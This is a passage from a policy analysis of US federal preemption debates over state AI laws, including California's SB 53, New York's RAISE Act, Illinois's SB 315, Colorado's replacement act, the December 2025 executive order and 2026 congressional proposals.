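Finally, the laws might contradict each other, so that no product could satisfy them all. Representative Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, warned of "a patchwork of conflicting State laws". Frazier wrote of contradictory laws in California, Colorado and New York. Neither Issa in his opening statement nor Frazier in his written testimony identified two duties that a company could not perform together, nor had Chilson and Thierer in 2022. Johnson, who opposed preemption, compared the situation to driving home to Georgia through states with different speed limits. The comparison works for rules on how businesses use AI, which a business can follow state by state, but not for rules on training, because a company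 cannot retrain its model for each state.

The argument that large states set rules for the whole country is also in tension with the argument that state laws contradict each other. If every company follows California's rule, there is in practice one national rule, and the objection is that California wrote it.

### Levine's evidence and the reply

Levine, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the economic case in his paper, which the libertarian Cato Institute published on 10 June. He argues that the cost of a regulation includes the products that never appear because of it. He calls this the "opportunity cost", which is hard to observe because nobody can count inventions that did not happen.

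His evidence is indirect. He reports that states considered more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted fewer than 100. He thinks laws regulating AI models are the most dangerous kind, but he names only two states that had enacted any, Colorado and Utah, and he approves of Utah's. He uses Europe as his example of the effects of regulation. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 venture capital investment in start-ups was 165% greater in the United States. He calls Europe's regulatory approach "a key culprit".

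These figures count bills and compare two economies, but they do not measure what any state AI law has cost. Colorado's law had not taken effect in June 2025, so nobody could have measured its cost in operation. The comparison is weak evidence about the effects of regulation even in Europe, because Europe differs from the United States in many other ways. The venture capital figure also predates the EU's AI Act becoming law. Levine is more convincing when he argues that the EU's general privacy law was hardest on start-ups and helped established companies that already had large compliance departments. The same could easily happen with AI audits.

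The Consumer Federation of America published a reply to the patchwork argument, *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland 2025), on the day of the September hearing. It responded to Thierer's prediction that California and New York would now take the lead in national AI policy. Winters and Weiland used a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. States had enacted 219 of the bills, 62% of them in states that Trump had won. California ranked only twelfth by number of laws. A separate tracker, limited to bills that would regulate private companies across many sectors, listed 56, six of which had passed.

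This makes it hard to treat the thousand bills as a measure of the patchwork. But it does not undermine Thierer's prediction, which was about market size, because one law in California can affect more companies than a dozen laws in North Dakota.

### The case for state experiment

Supporters of state action also argue that states learn from one another. Brennen gives the example of frontier-model bills. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act left out some of the most unpopular provisions of California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. After the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, Wiener added some similar provisions to SB 53, his new California bill. Hayley Tsukayama, a privacy advocate, said in the same interview that states take "big swings" and others adjust after seeing where the opposition comes from.

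By mid-2025, though, the lessons from this were mostly about politics. To find out whether a rule prevents harm, a state has to put it into force. Levine objects that such experiments also affect people outside the state, who may suffer from a mistake they had no part in.

### Who has the authority?

People who want limits on government power also disagree about whether the Constitution allows one state to impose those costs on another.

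Frazier's answer starts with the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that bound the states together before the Constitution. Under the Articles, the central government was weak, and New York charged fees on ships that passed through its waters. Frazier argues that the founders replaced the Articles partly to give the federal government authority over matters that affect the whole country's economic and political stability. He thinks frontier AI is such a matter, partly because it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that states therefore may not regulate its development even if Congress does nothing. He adds that the states are equals and that each one's authority ends at its border. If California decides how a laboratory trains its models, he argues, Texans are governed by legislators they cannot vote out.

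Frazier would still let states police deceptive practices, set conditions for their own software purchases and require disclosure in particular settings, because such rules govern the use of AI and not its development. By this test, much of Colorado's act, which places duties on employers and lenders, would be left to Colorado. The moratorium went further than Frazier's position, since it would also have barred many AI-specific rules on use.

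In *Federalism & Algorithms*, David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, argues that federal law can preempt state law, but "the absence of federal law cannot". He finds nothing in the Constitution that requires regulation to be efficient, and thinks most AI rules fall within a state's ordinary power to protect its residents' health and safety. He does not assume that states will regulate well, but he wants authority divided until Americans agree on what AI policy should achieve, so that no single institution controls the outcome. Frazier's history explains why Congress has power over interstate commerce, but does not establish that states lose their own power whenever Congress leaves that power unused.

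Charlie Bullock takes a position between them. He agrees with Frazier that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI development, which is largely a matter of interstate commerce, but he objects to the moratorium's breadth and timing. Frazier and Thierer cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as a precedent for removing state rules to create a national market. Bullock replies that the Act came after decades of experience with air travel and preempted only state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", leaving in place state laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning. An equivalent of the moratorium would have banned nearly all state regulation of aeroplanes.

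He tells a similar story about electricity. Cities did most of the regulating at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when homes first got electric power.

Bullock therefore wants Congress to preempt only well-defined categories of state law, and only after deciding what federal policy should apply to them, even if that policy is not to regulate. He also wants preemption to expire quickly so that Congress can revise it. He starts from a proposal by Dean Ball, the guest on RTP's earlier podcast about the states. Ball would create federal transparency rules in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination,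 disclosure and mental health. Bullock thinks the mental health category is too broad and that two years might be better. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, also recommended a three-year moratorium in June (Fung 2025, *New PPI Report Recommends Three-Year Moratorium on State-Level AI Regulation*).

Bullock concedes that his approach may let some bad state laws take effect. He expects those laws to strengthen the case for preemption, as Colorado's did before it was in force. A harder problem is that he argues for short preemption periods because AI is changing so fast, but his historical examples of trial and correction took decades.

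Republican officials made simpler arguments. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said that "just as a matter of federalism" states should be able to try different regimes. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, as did a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general, who said it would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws. Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025) reported in June that some Republican senators called the moratorium a "giveaway to Big Tech". Blackburn also had a state law to defend, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of artists' likenesses without their consent. Brennen thought the act was probably one of the main reasons the moratorium failed.

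### The dormant Commerce Clause and the pork case

Companies that object to a state law can ask a court to strike it down under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state laws burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. Courts are hardest on laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. They can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Frazier's argument would succeed most easily under a broader theory, that a law is invalid if in practice it controls what people do in other states.

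The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Pork producers argued that California was effectively regulating farms in other states, which supplied nearly all its pork. The Court refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws with such effects even when they do not discriminate against outsiders. The producers also lost their claim that the law excessively burdened interstate commerce, although the justices disagreed about why.

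A law that applies equally to every developer offering a model in California looks much like the pork law. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier argues that the two differ because farmers can build new pens to satisfy Californians, while training a second frontier model is a billion-dollar undertaking. This difference is real but mostly one of cost, so it supports a claim of excessive burden more than a claim about effects outside the state. A court would have to weigh that cost against the harm the law might prevent. If the law required only audits or a published safety plan, no one would need to train a second model. Frazier's testimony also relies on *Shelby County v. Holder* for the principle that states are equal, but that case was about Congress treating states unequally, not one state's law affecting another.

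*Ross* leaves Congress free to preempt state AI laws by statute. Because the decision makes lawsuits against these laws less promising, opponents have more reason to want such a statute.

### A model law for the states

An RTP piece favoured a remedy that states could adopt without Congress. *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, quotes it as calling a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) "the best option for states to ensure life-saving AI innovations can come about". ALEC is a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislatures to copy. The opinion is the author's own, and the magazine gives neither a name nor a date for the piece.

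ALEC finalised its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024. The model lets a company apply to the state for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes state rules for a fixed period, purpose and number of users. For example, a company with a new diagnostic tool might get a year's relief from one rule while it tries the tool on 500 patients, and the state can see whether it needed the rule. Regulators call this a sandbox. Utah and Texas have created AI sandboxes with different structures, and Levine also recommends sandboxes.

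A sandbox does little about the patchwork of state laws, since an agreement with Utah gives a company no relief in Colorado. But it does not impose one state's preferences on another, and the moratorium would probably have allowed it under its exception for laws that make AI easier to deploy. A sandbox could also produce some of the evidence missing from Levine's paper about what a particular state rule costs and what happens when the state lifts it.

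## Autumn 2025 to December 2026: how the states and Washington acted

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a lighter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law aimed at the safety of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. As Thierer had predicted, California and New York took the lead in national AI policy after the moratorium failed, though Illinois then went further than either state.

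### Three laws on frontier models

At their core, all three laws require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess its models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks it finds, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The harms they cover are much like those in SB 1047, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, with thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. None includes SB 1047's requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down.

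New York's act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the same group. SB 1047 instead based its coverage on the cost of training a model. A laboratory that spent $150 million training one model but earned $200 million a year would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements, but it is now exempt from most of the duties in both states.

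The frontier laws require almost nothing of a start-up with $1 million in revenue, and for a company with $500 million in revenue, a $50,000 audit costs 0.01% of revenue. This weakens the fixed-cost argument made by Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that large firms can manage a complicated mix of state laws while "capital-poor startups" cannot.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties have shrunk since SB 1047, which would have allowed a $15 million fine for a first violation involving a $150 million model. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation.

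The laws differ most on audits. Frazier and Thierer had warned in 2025 that New York and Illinois would both require regular outside audits. New York's legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition, and California's legislators added a similar one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Both states now ask only whether a developer used an outside evaluator. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) explains that the auditor reviews whether the developer is following its own policies. Thierer and Chilson's objection has less force here, as with SB 1047's audits.

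A laboratory could mostly meet all three laws with one compliance programme. It could write one framework covering every listed risk, report every incident by the shortest deadline, hire an auditor for Illinois and tell the other two states that it had done so. It would still have some separate paperwork, such as registering in New York. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, warns that some remaining differences may affect compliance. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences "minor but meaningful" and think the convergence matters more.

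*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) goes further and describes the three laws as one coherent regime. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. This is Levine's "Sacramento Effect", except that the strictest rule now comes from Illinois rather than California. Contributors were right that a few large states would set terms for the whole country, but these laws do not impose the contradictory duties they warned about. They also do not raise Frazier's hardest problem, that a laboratory cannot train a separate model for each state, because one set of tests and safeguards can count towards compliance in all three states.

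Free-market opinion is divided. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The defence bill and the executive order

While New York's governor was still deciding on the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried again to stop such laws. On 20 November 2025 they began a last-minute effort to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Bullock noted four days later that nobody had published the proposal's text. President Trump was calling for a single federal standard, and MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* records his complaints on social media about "Woke AI" and a patchwork of state rules. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

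On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Ropes & Gray sets out its main instructions:

- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and say when states that have them may lose certain broadband funds.
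- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones.
- The FTC must explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own purchases.

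An order like this can direct federal agencies, but it cannot displace a state law, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress has authorised. A developer that stopped publishing its safety framework in California because of the order could still be fined. A court would have to strike down or block the state law to free the developer from that duty. The federal government can sue a state or support someone else's suit, but either way it needs a legal theory, and Ropes & Gray finds weaknesses in the ones the order suggests.

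The pork case makes a dormant Commerce Clause challenge difficult. Ropes & Gray adds that a company may be able to offer a different version of an AI product to users in one state, which makes it harder to argue that the state is controlling conduct elsewhere. Frazier's point about training still holds, since a company can restrict a feature by location more easily than it can retrain a model. The FTC theory also has a problem, because states have long enforced their consumer protection laws alongside the federal one. The order also states that no national AI standard exists yet, so it is hard to say what the state laws conflict with.

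Republicans were still as divided as they had been in the summer. Lawfare's podcast about the order, *Scaling Laws*, refers in its description to a split between "Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists". ABC News reported that critics in both parties worried that blocking state regulation would be a gift to the largest AI companies. The Illinois bill later passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

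The agencies were slow to carry out the order. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026, found that only the Justice Department had met the March deadline, by setting up its task force on 9 January. The Commerce Department had not published its list or its funding notice, and the Federal Communications Commission could not begin until Commerce did.

Dunne nevertheless credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order cannot have caused the changes in Utah and Texas, which came months earlier. Utah amended its law in 2025, and Texas had narrowed its bill by that June. Colorado is a better example, though it too had begun to back away from its law before the order.

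### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's legislators failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI act in their regular 2025 session. Governor Polis called them back in August, and when the new proposals stalled too, they delayed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). In December the executive order singled out the Colorado act, alleging that it forces models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

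On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that. Jung calls this the task force's first win, but it was a limited one. The court granted the stay because the legislature was likely to replace the act, and Arnold & Porter point out that the stay was not a ruling on the merits. The legislature replaced the act in May, before any decision on whether it was constitutional.

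The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk management programme, the impact assessment and the annual review. Instead, it states that Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply when a company uses automated tools in important decisions. Developers must still tell deployers about a tool's proper uses, training data and limits, but no longer have to document its discrimination risks.

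The retailer in the earlier example, which has 400 employees and buys software to rank applicants, would no longer have to write an assessment every year. It would still have to tell applicants about the software beforehand, and let rejected applicants correct wrong data and request a human review of the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

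The new law comes much closer to relying on existing law, as Chilson and Thierer recommended in 2022, although it keeps the duty to notify applicants. But it is broader than the old law in one respect, because it can cover any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" if a company uses it to materially influence an important decision. This definition may cover simple scoring tools that few people would call AI, which is the kind of problem Chilson and Thierer feared loose definitions would cause.

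Their larger forecast, an onslaught of "algorithmic fairness" rules, looks only partly right. States did consider such bills, but Virginia's governor vetoed one, Texas required proof of intent and Colorado abandoned its duty of care. Connecticut, by contrast, adopted a law in 2026 that prevents employers from using an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim, though courts may treat testing for bias as a mitigating factor.

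The federal government still objects to Colorado's law. In a proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026, the FTC warned of a "balkanized or patchwork regulatory approach" and wrote that the new version of the law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. The FTC argues that developers who could be liable for discrimination will feel pressure to alter their models' outputs, and that doing so may deceive consumers in violation of federal law.

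If the FTC is right, a developer might be unable to comply with both Colorado and federal law. That comes closer to a real contradiction than anything the contributors had identified, although one of the conflicting duties is federal. The FTC's argument is also very broad, because the liability it objects to comes mainly from Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination act, and any such act puts the same pressure on a company that uses software. Frazier and Thierer had wanted laws of that kind to survive the moratorium.

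### RTP's coverage and the size of the patchwork

RTP seems to have produced only one item on state AI laws in this period, the podcast episode *An AI Roundup of 2025 and What Lies Ahead for 2026*, which the Federalist Society's *Kevin Frazier* page lists as Tech Roundup Episode 29. The Cato Institute's *Kevin Frazier reviews 2025's key AI legal and regulatory developments* describes Frazier's part as covering "all levels of government", which would include the states. The next episode was about age verification. Frazier also debated Bullock at Stanford in April 2026, but at a student Federalist Society symposium, not an RTP event.

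Contributors also commented on state AI laws outside the project. In January 2026, Frazier predicted that a flood of state bills with different definitions, standards and mandates would prompt federal action, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*. In March, Thierer discussed the more than a thousand state bills, and states trying to set national standards "from Albany or Sacramento", on the health policy podcast DC EKG, in the episode *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health Innovation with Adam Thierer* (2026).

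The predicted surge in state AI bills did occur. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June that legislators had introduced more bills than in the previous year, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. How much this burdens companies depends on what one counts.

Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The Institute for Family Studies (April 2026) counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws, and found that only 12% of the laws targeted developers. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* reports that the Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 bills after excluding those unlikely to affect private companies.

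| What is counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related state bills introduced in 2025 | More than 1,200 | Dunne |
| 2025 bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | Future of Privacy Forum, in DC Journal |
| AI-related state laws enacted in 2025 | Almost 150 | Dunne |
| 2025 laws that target developers | About 16 | Institute for Family Studies |
| State laws on frontier-model oversight, October 2026 | 3 | American Enterprise Institute |

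No company has to comply with everything counted in the first number, or even in the third. The Free State Foundation (2026) counted 726 bills pending in March 2026. They included a Minnesota ban on using certain consumer data to set individual prices, which would affect shops, and a New Jersey bill requiring safety tests of AI, which would affect developers. For a national employer that screens applicants with software, the patchwork is the hiring rules in Colorado, Connecticut, California and a few other places. Those rules differ in some ways. For instance, California lets people opt out of automated decisions, but Colorado does not. The employer can handle that difference by offering the opt-out everywhere or only in California.

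The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre usually sceptical of regulation, surveyed state AI bills in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* Roughly three-quarters of the bills it examined dealt with uses of AI, such as fraud or impersonation, rather than how developers build models. The paper concludes that Congress could preempt rules on model development and leave most state AI laws standing.

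The survey warns that a bill's label can be misleading. A state might call a bill an anti-fraud law but make developers liable for every fraud committed with their models, which would force them to redesign the models. Such a bill would count as a rule on use but work as a rule on development. Laws on use can also be expensive. Kristian Stout, the centre's director of innovation policy, argued in Reason that the patchwork "threatens to impose substantial costs". The survey does not contradict him, because it classifies bills by subject and does not measure their costs.

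### Congress from March to December 2026

Frazier's prediction that the flood of state AI legislation would prompt federal action has come true only in that Congress now has many proposals. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". That month Senator Blackburn, who had led the move to strike the moratorium, released a draft that would also preempt conflicting state laws. This was consistent with her position in 2025, when she never ruled out preemption.

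On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the most developed compromise. Their draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state rules "specifically targeting" the development of AI models, but only for three years, and would have left general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. Ball and Bullock had recommended similar limits. The draft would have required developers to report on risks and incidents to a federal centre, which would license independent organisations to audit large developers. Laboratories would have followed one federal law instead of three state laws, and Illinois's audit requirement would have applied nationwide.

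The draft satisfied few people. A House commission on AI, co-chaired by the Democrat Valerie Foushee, said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and key Republicans also criticised it. Anthropic, which would have had to comply with it, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law a month later, he complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

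The administration was also growing more worried about frontier models. In April Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House considered requiring a government review before models were released, but its June order set up only a voluntary review. A voluntary programme gives courts little reason to set aside a state's mandatory rules.

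By December the main proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would also set federal minimum standards that states could exceed, whereas supporters of preemption want federal law to limit how far states can go.

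Schiff's bill would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, the licensing system that Thierer and Chilson opposed in 2023. If Congress passed it in this form, companies would still have to undergo the annual audit that Illinois requires.
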